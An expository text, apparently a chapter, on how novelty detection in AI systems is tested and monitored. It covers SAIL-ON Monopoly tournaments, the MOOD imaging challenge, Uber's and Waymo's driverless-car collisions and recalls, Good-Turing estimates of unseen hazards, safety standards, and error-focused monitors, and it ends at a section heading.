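A working group of participants sorted novelties into eight levels, which Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues (2023) list in *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*. The last column illustrates each level with a possible change to Monopoly:

| Level | What is new | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things that don't make choices | A third die |
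| Agents | Things that do make choices | A new type of opponent |
| Actions | What other agents do | Opponents start taking out loans |
| Relations | Fixed relationships between things | Two streets swap places |
| Interactions | Behaviour that affects several things | Two opponents collude |
| Rules | Constraints on everything | Building no longer requires a full colour group |
| Goals | What other agents want | An opponent tries to ruin one player instead of winning |
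| Events | Changes that no agent directly caused | All rents double after 50 rounds |

At each level, the novelty can be a new class, a new attribute or a new representation, which makes 24 combinations. In Monopoly, a new type of building is a class novelty, a changed rent is an attribute novelty, and a scrambled board is a representation novelty. Participants also graded novelties as easy, medium or hard to adapt to.

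The levels serve much the same purpose as the National Academies committee's dimensions of variability. Scheirer, who helped write the formal framework, lists as an open question whether a novelty hierarchy has any theoretical basis.

### A tournament of Monopoly

Kejriwal and Thomas built GNOME, the simulator for the Monopoly tests. An agent from an outside team plays against three rule-based opponents that can't adapt to novelty. The agent plays a sequence of games, called a tournament, and isn't allowed to go offline and retrain when something changes.

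In one of their examples, a tournament has 40 games and the novelty arrives at game 10. The first nine games are ordinary Monopoly and show how often the agent normally wins. Suppose that from game 10 onwards the evaluators add a third die, without telling the agent. Every later game has the third die too. (In a harder version, the number of dice varies from game to game between three and five.)

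The extra die changes which properties are worth owning. With two dice, a player on Park Place has a 1 in 36 chance of landing on Boardwalk next, by rolling two ones. With three dice, the lowest roll is three, so the player always passes it. In general, players become less likely to land on two streets of the same colour in a row, which lowers the income from a colour group. The railways can still earn a lot, so an agent that understood the change might try harder to get all four.

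The agent has to send a signal when it is confident that something is new. Suppose it does so in game 12 and has these results:

| Games | Won | Share won |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9, before the change | 6 of 9 | 67% |
| 10–19 | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| 20–40 | 14 of 21 | 67% |

The agent detected the change two games late. It won 17 of the 31 games after the change, or 55%, but had recovered completely by the end. Kejriwal and Thomas therefore record both the average win rate after the change and the result near the end. If the agent had also sent a signal in game 7, that would have been a false alarm, and the tournament wouldn't count as a correct detection. Evaluators repeat the tournament several times for each novelty because a few lucky rolls can decide a game.

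#### When the delay should start

Evaluators also have to decide when to start counting the delay. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) counts from when the novelty first becomes observable, which may be later than when it was introduced. Players can see a third die at the first roll, but may not see a change in the price of selling a house until somebody sells one.

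The same problem comes up in games based on Angry Birds, in which a player shoots birds at structures that protect pigs. One novelty in *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021) makes pigs fall more slowly, so a player has to make a pig fall to see it. An agent that only watches would miss some novelties that it could easily have found by acting. The paper's experiment used 20 human volunteers, since no suitable agents were publicly available, and recorded how many shots each needed to notice a novelty.

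Other novelties need repeated observations. Suppose a die starts landing on six a third of the time instead of a sixth, with the other numbers equally likely. On average, each roll then favours the biased explanation over the fair one by

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\ln\frac{1/3}{1/6} + \tfrac{2}{3}\ln\frac{2/15}{1/6} \approx 0.082$$

on a logarithmic scale. Making the biased explanation 1,000 times likelier than the fair one requires a total of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$, or about 84 rolls. Games in the simulator can last for hundreds of trips around the board, so this would take only a small part of one game. But the calculation assumes that the agent was already keeping track of the dice and had this particular bias in mind. Having enough rolls is the easy part.

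### How the Monopoly agents performed

Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, report the results of an independent evaluation in which their agent did best on most measures. Each trial had 100 games, with one novelty added at some point. "Detected" is the share of trials in which the agent signalled the novelty without an earlier false alarm:

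| Novelty | Detected | Detected, best rival | Games won | Games won, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76% | 64% |
| Class, easy | 40% | 20% | 71% | 58% |
| Class, medium | 47% | 20% | 65% | 62% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 24% | 29% | 43% |
| Attribute, easy | 90% | 80% | 70% | 62% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 20% | 62% | 46% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 3% | 75% | 58% |
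| Representation, medium | 32% | 13% | 78% | 51% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 20% | 82% | 68% |

The agent was good at detecting changed attributes but failed on more than half of the trials with new classes and up to two thirds of those with new representations. Its method probably explains much of this. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues gave it a list of expected values, such as rents and the odds for each die, which it compared with what it observed. The simulator supplied some of the values directly, so detecting a changed rent could be as simple as comparing two numbers. The agent could also detect extra dice, dice with extra sides and biased dice, because its developers had anticipated all three. But a new type of object might not match anything on the list.

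Better detection often didn't lead to more wins. With medium and hard representation novelties, the agent failed to detect the change in about two thirds of trials, yet it won slightly more often than in ordinary Monopoly. Most of the changes it missed were presumably harmless, like the change in gravity in CartPole. With hard class novelties, it detected the change twice as often as the best rival but won only 29% of its games, compared with the rival's 43%. These results illustrate Scheirer's remark that novelty detection isn't inherently useful by itself.

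Sometimes the best response to a novelty is to do nothing. In *OpenMIND*, Musliner, Pelican and colleagues describe an agent for Polycraft, a game in which players gather materials and make things from them. Turning trees into logs takes less effort with an axe, so an agent that finds one should use it. But if the agent finds only the recipe for an axe, it should notice the recipe and then ignore it, because making an axe takes more effort than it could save in a single game.

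Gopalakrishnan and colleagues could not say which class novelties had defeated their agent, because the evaluators were still keeping the details hidden. This secrecy makes failures harder to diagnose. A developer whose detector misses a rare skin condition can look at the photographs and work out why, but a SAIL-ON team might learn only that its agent had failed on 52% of trials in some category.

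#### False alarms that raise the score

The detection scores are harder to interpret than they look, because even random alarms earn some credit. Suppose an agent ignores the board and raises an alarm in each game with probability *q*. If the novelty starts at game *k* of 100, the agent gets credit when it stays silent for the first $k-1$ games and then raises at least one alarm in the rest. The probability of this is

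$$(1-q)^{k-1} - (1-q)^{100}$$

If the novelty is equally likely to start at any game, the best choice of *q* is about 0.018, or one alarm every 55 games. The agent then gets credit in about 30% of trials. This is close to the 32% the leading agent scored on medium and hard representation novelties, and higher than the best rival's score in seven of the nine categories.

The random agent would raise a false alarm before the novelty in about 53% of trials, so reporting the false-alarm rate separately would show that it was guessing. Musliner and colleagues saw the same effect in their agent for Science Birds, a version of Angry Birds, which originally had a detector that raised partly random false alarms. Removing the detector lowered both the false-alarm rate and the share of trials with a correct detection. They conclude that false alarms helped their score because novelties were so common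 in the evaluation. The same detector would be a nuisance in a car or a hospital, where novelties are much rarer.

### Hidden anomalies in medical scans

Medical imaging has a contest that also depends on secrecy. The Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis (MOOD) challenge, first held in 2020, gives entrants brain MRI and abdominal CT scans to learn what is normal. Entrants then submit a program, and the organisers run it on test scans that the entrants never see. The program has to score each scan as a whole and locate any anomaly in it. The contest has no sequence of games, so it can't measure delay or recovery.

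Since entrants had no hidden anomalies to train on, some of them made their own. One of the strongest entries in 2020, by Jeremy Tan and colleagues at Imperial College London, used a method called foreign patch interpolation. They took the same region from two normal scans, *a* and *b*, and replaced it in the first scan with a mixture of both:

$$(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,b$$

They then trained a network to estimate α at each point. A high estimate meant that the tissue there didn't seem to belong to the rest of the scan. A network can learn to recognise traces of the editing in these patches, as it can with objects pasted into road scenes. Varying α and the patch size makes this less likely, because many of the edits are faint.

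The organisers, led by David Zimmerer at the German Cancer Research Center, reported that every entry's performance varied greatly from one anomaly to another, which made it hard to recommend any of them for clinical use. They also found that an entry's rank in the challenge closely matched its performance on a simple toy test set. This makes the toy set a convenient practice test for developers, but it also suggests that detecting the hidden anomalies took much the same abilities as detecting simple artificial ones. Keeping a test secret stops entrants from tuning their systems to it, but the anomalies in it may still be unsurprising.

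### What developers still knew

SAIL-ON developers didn't know the test novelties, but they knew which categories the novelties could come from. DARPA's call required inventors and developers to revise the hierarchy of novelty together and to meet about every six months. According to Musliner and colleagues, the inventors also released a few example novelties of different types. A team could therefore reasonably build a separate check for each of the eight levels in the hierarchy, but a carmaker has no such list for the changes its cars will meet on the road.

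Scheirer argues for a firewall between those who generate novelties and those who build detectors. The space of possible novelties is unlimited, so even a small hint can make the search much easier. He also advises making the set of possible novelties too large for developers to write a rule for each.

The simulator can also leak information. An agent might notice a new field in the data it receives and raise an alarm without understanding anything about the game. Kejriwal and Thomas ask teams not to use such cues, and admit that these evaluations always need some good faith. Bugs are a related problem. Musliner and colleagues list "Simulation Bug or Novelty?" among their lessons, and secrecy makes that question harder to answer because developers can't simply ask the inventors whether a strange result was intended.

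### Whether an invented novelty is unforeseen

Boult and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that any theory that works by constructing novelties must be incomplete because the states and transformations it can construct form a closed world. This seems right, but the closed world could still be large. Chess, for example, has few rules, yet players regularly reach positions that nobody has seen before.

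DARPA said it preferred unpredictable generators to ones that select from a long list of prepared situations, but in practice the test sets were small. Although Kejriwal and Thomas's generator could produce and combine hundreds of novelties, their evaluations used a library of about 45 to 50. If those novelties were a random sample of what the inventors might have thought of, an agent that detected all 50 could still miss up to about 6% of the rest.

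Researchers could estimate how many novelties the inventors are able to think of by asking two teams to work separately. Suppose each team writes 50 novelties and 10 appear on both lists. A method similar to the one ecologists use to count fish would estimate that both teams draw from a pool of 50 × 50 / 10 = 250 novelties. The true number would probably be higher, because ideas that occur to everybody would inflate the overlap. Even an exact count would leave out novelties that such teams can't think of.

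The assumption that invented novelties are representative of real ones also remains. People who invent novelties for Monopoly choose changes that are interesting, that the software can represent, and that leave the game playable. One of the demonstration novelties recoloured every street outside a single colour group, and the resulting games tended to go on forever because none of the demonstration agents could adapt. Novelties in real environments don't have to meet these conditions. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes work on mapping possible military novelties to categories from a general theory of novelty. Such a mapping could reveal gaps in the categories, but it wouldn't show how often each kind of novelty occurs, which a developer needs to know to predict an error rate.

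Inventing novelties in secret is still clearly better than letting developers write their own tests. In Monopoly, an agent failed on most of the trials with new classes even though its developers had thought carefully about what might change. If they had written the test themselves, it would probably have consisted mainly of changes to rents and dice, and the agent would have looked much better than it was.

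### Using up a novelty

SAIL-ON's novelties had to stay secret from developers to remain novel. Agents started each trial without any memory of earlier ones, so they couldn't learn a novelty in one trial and recognise it in the next. But developers who knew about a novelty could change their agent to handle it before the next evaluation.

Kejriwal and Thomas periodically release small sets of used novelties and test the next versions of the agents on the rest. The releases let teams study their failures, which secrecy otherwise prevents, but they also shrink the supply of secret novelties. If the evaluators released five novelties after each round, a library of 50 would last ten rounds, and the last round would test agents on only five.

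Unreleased novelties also become less useful as tests, though more slowly. If a team submits a new version of its agent for each evaluation and keeps whichever changes raised its score, then after enough rounds the agent will partly fit the hidden novelties, even if nobody on the team ever finds out what they are. Reporting only a few broad scores and holding evaluations less often both slow this down. The only full remedy is to keep inventing new novelties, which means paying a second team for as long as the first is building agents.

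## Finding novelty after driverless cars enter service

Once a company's driverless cars are on public roads, they meet new objects and situations about as often as these occur there. The company therefore doesn't have to pay a second team to invent stand-ins for real novelties. But a car has to cope with each new kind of novelty before anyone has data on it.

Two well-documented collisions show how hard it can be to say whether the novelty was an object, a combination of objects, or the way they behaved.

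### A woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car fitted with Uber's driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the system classified her:

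| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
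| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system used "other" for unknown objects and treated them all as stationary. Whenever it reclassified an object, it also stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It tracked the woman for more than five seconds but repeatedly discarded the evidence that she was crossing the road.

Neither pedestrians nor bicycles were new to the system, and people often push bicycles. But the design did not consider pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, as she did. Anyone could have foreseen such a crossing, since Arizona has a law against it. The NTSB lists the system's inability to handle it among the "anticipated" risks that Uber had managed inadequately. In Dietterich's terms, the event was in the known universe but not in the modelled one.

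A better novelty detector might not have saved her, because the system had already classified her as "other", its label for unknown objects, several times, starting 5.2 seconds before impact. At 44.6 miles an hour, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits for automatic braking, a distance it would travel in just over two seconds at that speed. The National Academies committee recommends giving a very large margin of safety to any novel object that seems able to move. Uber's system instead assumed that an unknown object would stay where it was.

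When Uber's system detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second in case of a false alarm. In Tempe it detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid a collision within its braking limits. The design also ruled out hard braking just to make a collision less severe. Uber was relying on the human operator to intervene, but she was looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash.

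#### What the fleet's records contained

Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Pedestrians had probably crossed between junctions on some of those trips, but a crossing may not produce an incident report if the operator brakes or the pedestrian waits. Uber's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and no test car hit a pedestrian. A developer using only these records to decide what to fix would have worked on rear-end collisions.

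Until late 2017, a second operator sat in each of Uber's self-driving cars and noted unusual events. Uber then gave that job to the driver, who recorded events by tapping a tablet. The change let Uber put more cars on the road, but it left nobody whose main job was to notice events the driving system had failed to detect.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The repair seems to have depended less on new data than on a decision to model well-known pedestrian behaviour.

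### A pickup towed backwards in Phoenix

The collision in Phoenix on 11 December 2023 is closer to a real surprise. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a tow truck was driving straight along a shared turning lane, pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the next lane, where a driverless Waymo car hit it from behind. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt.

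The Washington Examiner's *Self-driving taxi company recalls software after crashes in Phoenix* quotes Waymo as blaming a "persistent orientation mismatch" between a pickup and the tow truck pulling it. A vehicle normally travels roughly the way its wheels point, and a trailer follows the vehicle in front. The pickup did neither, so Waymo's software wrongly predicted where it would go.

The tow truck and the pickup were both familiar objects, but their unfamiliar arrangement made the pickup move in an unfamiliar way. A detector that scored each object separately might have flagged neither. To raise an alarm, a detector would have had to score the relationship between them or detect that the pickup kept departing from its predicted path.

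This event was foreseeable in the sense that nothing about it was unknown. A tow-truck driver could probably have described a badly towed pickup. An engineer following the National Academies committee's advice might also have reached it by treating the angle between a towing vehicle and its load as a dimension of variability. But the engineer would have had thousands of other angles, loads and lane positions to consider, and little reason to put this one near the top of a list. A list long enough to include it might have been too long to test.

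Waymo began updating its cars nine days after the collisions and finished on 12 January 2024. It filed a recall covering 444 vehicles the following month. (For a driverless fleet, a recall is often a formal notice of a software update, and Waymo (2024) says its service was not interrupted.)

The second collision shows a weakness of fleets. Cars running the same software are likely to fail in the same way until the company updates them. Human drivers differ, so one driver's mistake is a poor guide to whether the next will repeat it.

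### Waymo's later recalls

Waymo's later recalls make it possible to check what kinds of event cause trouble once a fleet is in service:

| Recall filed | What the cars encountered | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | A pickup towed backwards at an angle | Mispredicted its motion |
| May 2025 | Chains, gates and similar barriers | Hit them |
| December 2025 | Stopped school buses | Stopped, then drove on too early |
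| May 2026 | Flooded lanes on faster roads | Slowed but might not stop |
| June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | Entered and drove at speed |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | Entered and kept driving |
| November 2026 | Officers directing traffic by hand | Drove on after losing sight of an officer |

(The table omits a 2024 recall over a collision with a utility pole.)

A learner driver knows about everything in the middle column except the towed pickup, and chains and school buses would be on almost any list of things a car should handle. These failures mostly came from handling foreseen things badly. However, recalls are a biased sample of surprises, because a company is more likely to recall its cars over a recurring fault than over a strange event that happens once and harms nobody.

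#### School buses

The school bus recall began after a car in Georgia stopped for a bus and then drove around it. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the car passed close to children who were getting off. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that stopped cars could start moving again before the bus turned off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm. Uber's operators were supposed to record outside events of interest in 2018, and the NTSB gave a stopped school bus as an example.

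Waymo updated its software on 17 November 2025 and said its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had made the update. A year later, NHTSA began investigating whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had occurred after the repair, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

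#### Floods and closed lanes

The flood recall also involved a failure after detection. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow but not stop after detecting a lane that could be too flooded to cross. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim measure (The Next Web, *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road*, 2026), which narrowed the operational domain while engineers worked on the software.

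The construction-zone failures came in clusters. The Washington Times (2026) reports one incident near Phoenix on 11 April, five on 19 April, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons: the cars failed to recognise the zone, or they put too much priority on avoiding other hazards. Collecting more pictures of cones could help with the first problem but not the second.

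Waymo resumed freeway trips that summer. Its cars again entered closed lanes in the autumn, eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three times on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. California's motor vehicle department then banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports. Waymo stopped all freeway trips in the United States. It was still working on a repair on 20 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

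#### An officer hidden by traffic

The other November recall followed a collision on 8 May 2026. AutoSpies describes a car that stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into another vehicle. The car apparently stopped taking the signal into account once the officer was out of view. Uber's system had similarly discarded its earlier information about a pedestrian each time it reclassified her. In both cases, each moment may have looked ordinary enough by itself, so a detector that scored single images would have had little to flag.

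#### A power cut across San Francisco

Sometimes a situation is new only in its scale. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a confirmation request to remote staff. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. No individual car had encountered an unknown object, and testing one car at one dark light would probably not have revealed the problem.

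Other investigations concern familiar dangers. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing what Waymo reported as minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation, but a child running into the road is a risk carmakers already test for.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose a company decides to drive until it has enough evidence that its cars are safe. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND worked out in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far it would have to go. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet had the same rate, the probability of driving *n* miles without a death would be

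$$e^{-1.09 \times 10^{-8}\, n}$$

Setting this to 5% gives *n* ≈ 275 million miles. If a fleet drives that far without a death, its death rate is, with 95% confidence, no higher than the human rate. This is the same 3/*n* rule used for skin conditions, with *n* now counting miles. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

In 2016, driving 275 million miles looked close to impossible, because a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed 12.5 years. Fleets have since grown. In 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's total at more than 100 million miles, with about two million more each week. At that weekly rate, 275 million miles would take about two years and eight months.

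The calculation assumes that the software and the roads stay the same. Waymo updates its software often, so strictly speaking, the miles driven with an old version are evidence only about that version. Discarding them all would go too far, because most updates change little, but nobody knows exactly how much the old miles should count.

Data on deaths from all causes also provide little information about novelty. To show that novel hazards alone caused fewer than a tenth as many deaths per mile as human drivers do in total, a company would need to drive 2.75 billion miles without a death from a novel hazard. That would take about 26 years at two million miles a week.

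#### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

A fleet's log of surprises can answer a more useful question: how likely is the next surprise to be of a kind that isn't in the log yet? Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a simple estimate, which Good published in 1953. Let *N* be the number of surprises in the log and $n_1$ the number whose kind appears only once. Then

$$\Pr(\text{next surprise is of an unseen kind}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N}$$

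If 300 of 2,000 logged surprises are the only ones of their kind, the estimated chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is 15%. We can see why by treating each logged surprise in turn as if it were the next one, and checking whether the other 1,999 include another of its kind. We would find no match for 300 of the 2,000.

The method works without a list of the missing kinds or a guess about how many there are. It partly addresses the National Academies committee's question about how to estimate what the training data lack, although it estimates how often missing kinds occur, not how many exist. An entomologist could apply it to a kicknet catch by counting the species caught only once.

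It assumes that the surprises are independent draws from an unchanging world. Two cars hit the Phoenix pickup, so it would appear in the log twice and wouldn't count as a kind seen once, although the fleet had met only one such pickup. The 13 construction-zone incidents in spring 2026 fell on three days, so they were probably not independent either. Such repeats make the log look more complete than it is. Moving into a new city or onto freeways also changes which surprises the cars are likely to meet.

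Someone also has to decide what counts as a kind of event. If Waymo logged all its spring and autumn incidents as "closed lane", they would all count as one kind. If it logged each layout of cones separately, most might be unique, and the estimated share of unseen kinds would be much higher. A sensible rule is to group events that the same repair would fix, but the autumn incidents suggest that engineers can't always tell which events those are.

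Most importantly, the log contains only the surprises that somebody noticed, so a Good-Turing estimate of 15% does not account for events that the car handled wrongly and nobody recorded.

#### The heavy tail

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that fixing surprises one at a time may hardly improve safety, depending on how the surprises are distributed. Fixing 45 kinds of surprise removes 90% of surprises if there are 50 equally likely kinds, but only 0.09% if there are 50,000.

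Real surprises are presumably a mixture of common and rare kinds. Suppose that half come from 50 common kinds and half from 50,000 rare ones. Fixing 45 of the common kinds removes 45% of all surprises, and fixing the other five removes another 5%. The next 45 repairs remove only 0.045% of the original number, leaving almost half the surprises. A company that extrapolated from its early repairs would therefore greatly overestimate its later progress.

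Good-Turing estimation can help distinguish these cases. It estimates the probability that the next surprise will be of an unseen kind from the share of logged surprises whose kind appears only once. With 50 equally likely kinds, a log of 2,000 surprises would contain each kind about 40 times, and almost certainly none just once. With 50,000 equally likely kinds, about 1,920 of the 2,000 surprises would be the only examples of their kinds in the log, so the estimate would be 96%. A company can therefore check how heavy its tail of rare surprises is before promising that a few more months of repairs will be enough. Outsiders cannot make the same check unless the company shares its log.

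Koopman's argument is strongest if each repair fixes only one kind of surprise. Repairing the Phoenix fault with a rule for pickups towed backwards would remove only one rare kind. A repair that made the software rely more on how an object has been moving and less on which way it points might also cover sliding cars and badly loaded trailers. If every repair fixed 100 kinds, 45 repairs would remove 9% of the surprises in the 50,000-kind case instead of 0.09%, which would still leave 91%.

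### From detecting a surprise to repairing the system

The National Academies committee says that many systems in open worlds need an "outer loop" for turning surprises into repairs:

1. Detect that something is novel.
2. Characterise it, which means working out what it is and when it causes trouble.
3. Collect data on it, including separate data for checking the repair.
4. Retrain the affected components, and change the planning software if necessary.

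The paradox of collecting novelty remains in this loop because each repair makes a novel input familiar, so the loop has to start again with whatever the fleet encounters next.

The second step is often the hardest. Dietterich considers a new category of object an easy case, because engineers can collect examples and retrain the detector. It is harder when something hides an object in a new way. Engineers may then make the car drive more cautiously when it is uncertain, or add a sensor that the obstruction doesn't affect. A new type of hazard is harder still, because engineers have to work out the conditions that produce it and may find that the software has no variable for one of them. The case of the hidden police officer seems to be a mixture of these, because the car needed to represent an instruction that still applied after the officer was out of sight.

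The loop also takes time. The Phoenix repair took 32 days from the collisions to the last update. At two million miles a week, a fleet would drive about nine million miles in that time, many of them on the faulty software. A hazard that occurs once every million miles would occur about nine times before every car was repaired. A company can limit this exposure by suspending service, as Waymo did on freeways, but it would have to do so before it understood the problem.

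### Near misses

Waiting for collisions is a slow and harmful way to find new hazards. If only one in 100 encounters with a hazard ends in a collision, a company that also records near misses has about 100 times as many examples, and will probably get its first one before anyone is hurt. Dietterich points to research on organisations that run dangerous systems with few accidents. These organisations assume that their systems have failures they haven't yet observed, and treat every near miss as a symptom of one.

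Some near misses are easy to record. If the designers want a car to stay two metres from pedestrians, software can log every time it comes closer. But Dietterich describes a near miss that this rule doesn't catch. A pedestrian sees a car coming and jumps out of the way, and the car passes more than two metres away. The car records nothing, although only the pedestrian's reaction prevented a collision.

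Detecting this near miss requires estimating what would have happened if the pedestrian had not reacted. Software could take the pedestrian's position and speed shortly before the jump, extend the path forward, and check whether it would have crossed the car's. But this relies on predicting how people move, and a faulty prediction may have caused the near miss. In Tempe, if the woman had stopped in the next lane 2.5 seconds before the car reached her, Uber's system would have logged a bicycle in the next lane, as predicted, and no sign of danger.

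Engineers can reduce this problem by using a different prediction method for the review than for driving. A review can also use later events, such as a pedestrian's sudden change of speed, that the car could not have detected in time.

Other people can report what a car doesn't notice. In Austin, the school district told NHTSA about the five later incidents. Passing a stopped school bus usually causes no collision, so a fleet that logged only collisions would have no record of it. NHTSA thought there had probably been earlier incidents like the one in Georgia, given how far Waymo's cars had driven (Brady, 2025).

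### How safety standards treat unknown hazards

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers dangers that arise when a car's equipment works as designed but the design can't cope with the situation. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Under the standard, developers should make known hazardous scenarios safe by changing the design or restricting where the car operates. They should look for unknown hazardous scenarios using long test drives, varied simulations and monitoring after release, so that they can deal with the ones they find.

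The Phoenix collisions moved one scenario from unknown to known. The Tempe crash is harder to excuse under this scheme, because a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk was a known hazardous scenario to anyone who had considered it. The standard requires developers to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, using criteria they set and justify themselves, but it doesn't require them to prove that no unknown hazards remain.

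UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped to write, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument in which evidence supports every claim about safety. The standard also requires developers to keep looking for unknown hazards, and calls for them to track indicators that would show when a claim is no longer true. For example, a safety case might claim that a car stays stopped until a school bus retracts its stop arm. One car that sets off early is evidence against the claim, even if no child is nearby.

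Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, likewise want developers to maintain the safety case throughout a system's life. Monitoring should log any evidence that would invalidate the safety case, and a plan written in advance should specify the immediate response to an alert and how engineers will assess and correct the problem. Such a plan is more useful than a promise to learn from experience, because it commits the company to a response before it knows how expensive that response will be. But developers still have to decide what to measure. They can write an indicator for stop arms because they already know about them, but for unforeseen hazards they have to rely on general signs, such as sudden braking or objects that keep departing from their predicted paths.

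### Whether fleet data are enough

The case for relying on fleet data is stronger than it was in 2018. A fleet that drives two million miles a week will encounter a once-in-100-million-miles hazard about once a year, and a fleet ten times as large will encounter it about every five weeks. One car's experience can improve all the others, whereas a human driver who learns from encountering a badly towed pickup improves only their own driving. The fleet doesn't have to encounter every kind of hazard to be worth using, since human drivers also handle some novelties badly. Brady reports that two independent analyses support Waymo's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers.

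A defender of fleet data can also accept the heavy tail and argue that if the remaining kinds of novel event are all extremely rare, they may cause little harm in total, even though there are many of them. Passengers care about how often they get hurt, not how many kinds of event engineers have yet to see.

These are good arguments for putting a car on the road, but they are weaker as an answer to the problem of novelty data. A car can fail at almost everything new and still have a low overall injury rate if new things are rare enough, so the rate gives little warning of what will happen if they become common. E-scooters, for example, spread through major cities within a few years. A log from before they arrived would have contained very few of them, and its Good-Turing estimate would have applied to the streets as they were then.

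Waymo's record also gives reasons to doubt the last step of the loop. Its cars met school buses and closed lanes repeatedly, and the company collected data and updated the software. Similar incidents still followed, even though the problems were known and there were plenty of examples. This may be partly because the fleet was growing and driving in more places, which would produce more incidents even if each car had improved. Outsiders can't tell how much the updates helped without knowing how many school buses and closed lanes the cars handled correctly.

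Even a perfect loop would start with a car encountering something for which it had no data. The outcome then depends on whether the car detects that something is wrong and can respond safely.

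## Detecting robot failures without examples of failure

A car can detect that something is going wrong without recognising what is new. In Phoenix, the pickup kept departing from its predicted path, and software could have detected this without data on improper towing. If detectors looked for failure instead of novelty, developers might not need examples of unforeseen situations. Another hope is that few things will be novel to models pretrained on much of the internet.

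### Errors as the target

Guérin and colleagues make the case for the first approach. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor's job is to catch a model's errors, and that novelty is only a proxy for them. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $\Omega(x)$ the right one, the model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

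An ideal monitor accepts every input the model gets right and rejects all others. An ideal novelty detector would also reject unfamiliar inputs that the model gets right. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Anyone with the labels can count these errors, but it is hard to say at which step the photographs became novel.

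Models also get some familiar inputs wrong, and a perfect novelty detector would miss all of those errors. In 18 tests where the novel inputs came from new classes, it would usually have missed more than 7% of the network's errors.

That percentage depends heavily on how common novelties are. Suppose a classifier with 94% accuracy on familiar images receives 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 novel ones. It makes 600 errors on the familiar images and is wrong about every novel one. A perfect novelty detector catches only the errors on novel images, so it misses 600 of 10,600 errors, or about 6%. With only 100 novel images and the same 10,000 familiar ones, it misses 600 of 700, or about 86%.

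This argument for measuring errors is good but solves only part of the data problem. Developers can collect errors on familiar inputs through ordinary testing, but they still need novel inputs to collect the errors those inputs cause. Failure detection avoids this need only if failures look alike whatever caused them. That is more plausible for robots than for image classifiers, since a dropped cup looks the same whether a new table or a new lamp caused the robot's mistake.

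### Learning from successful runs

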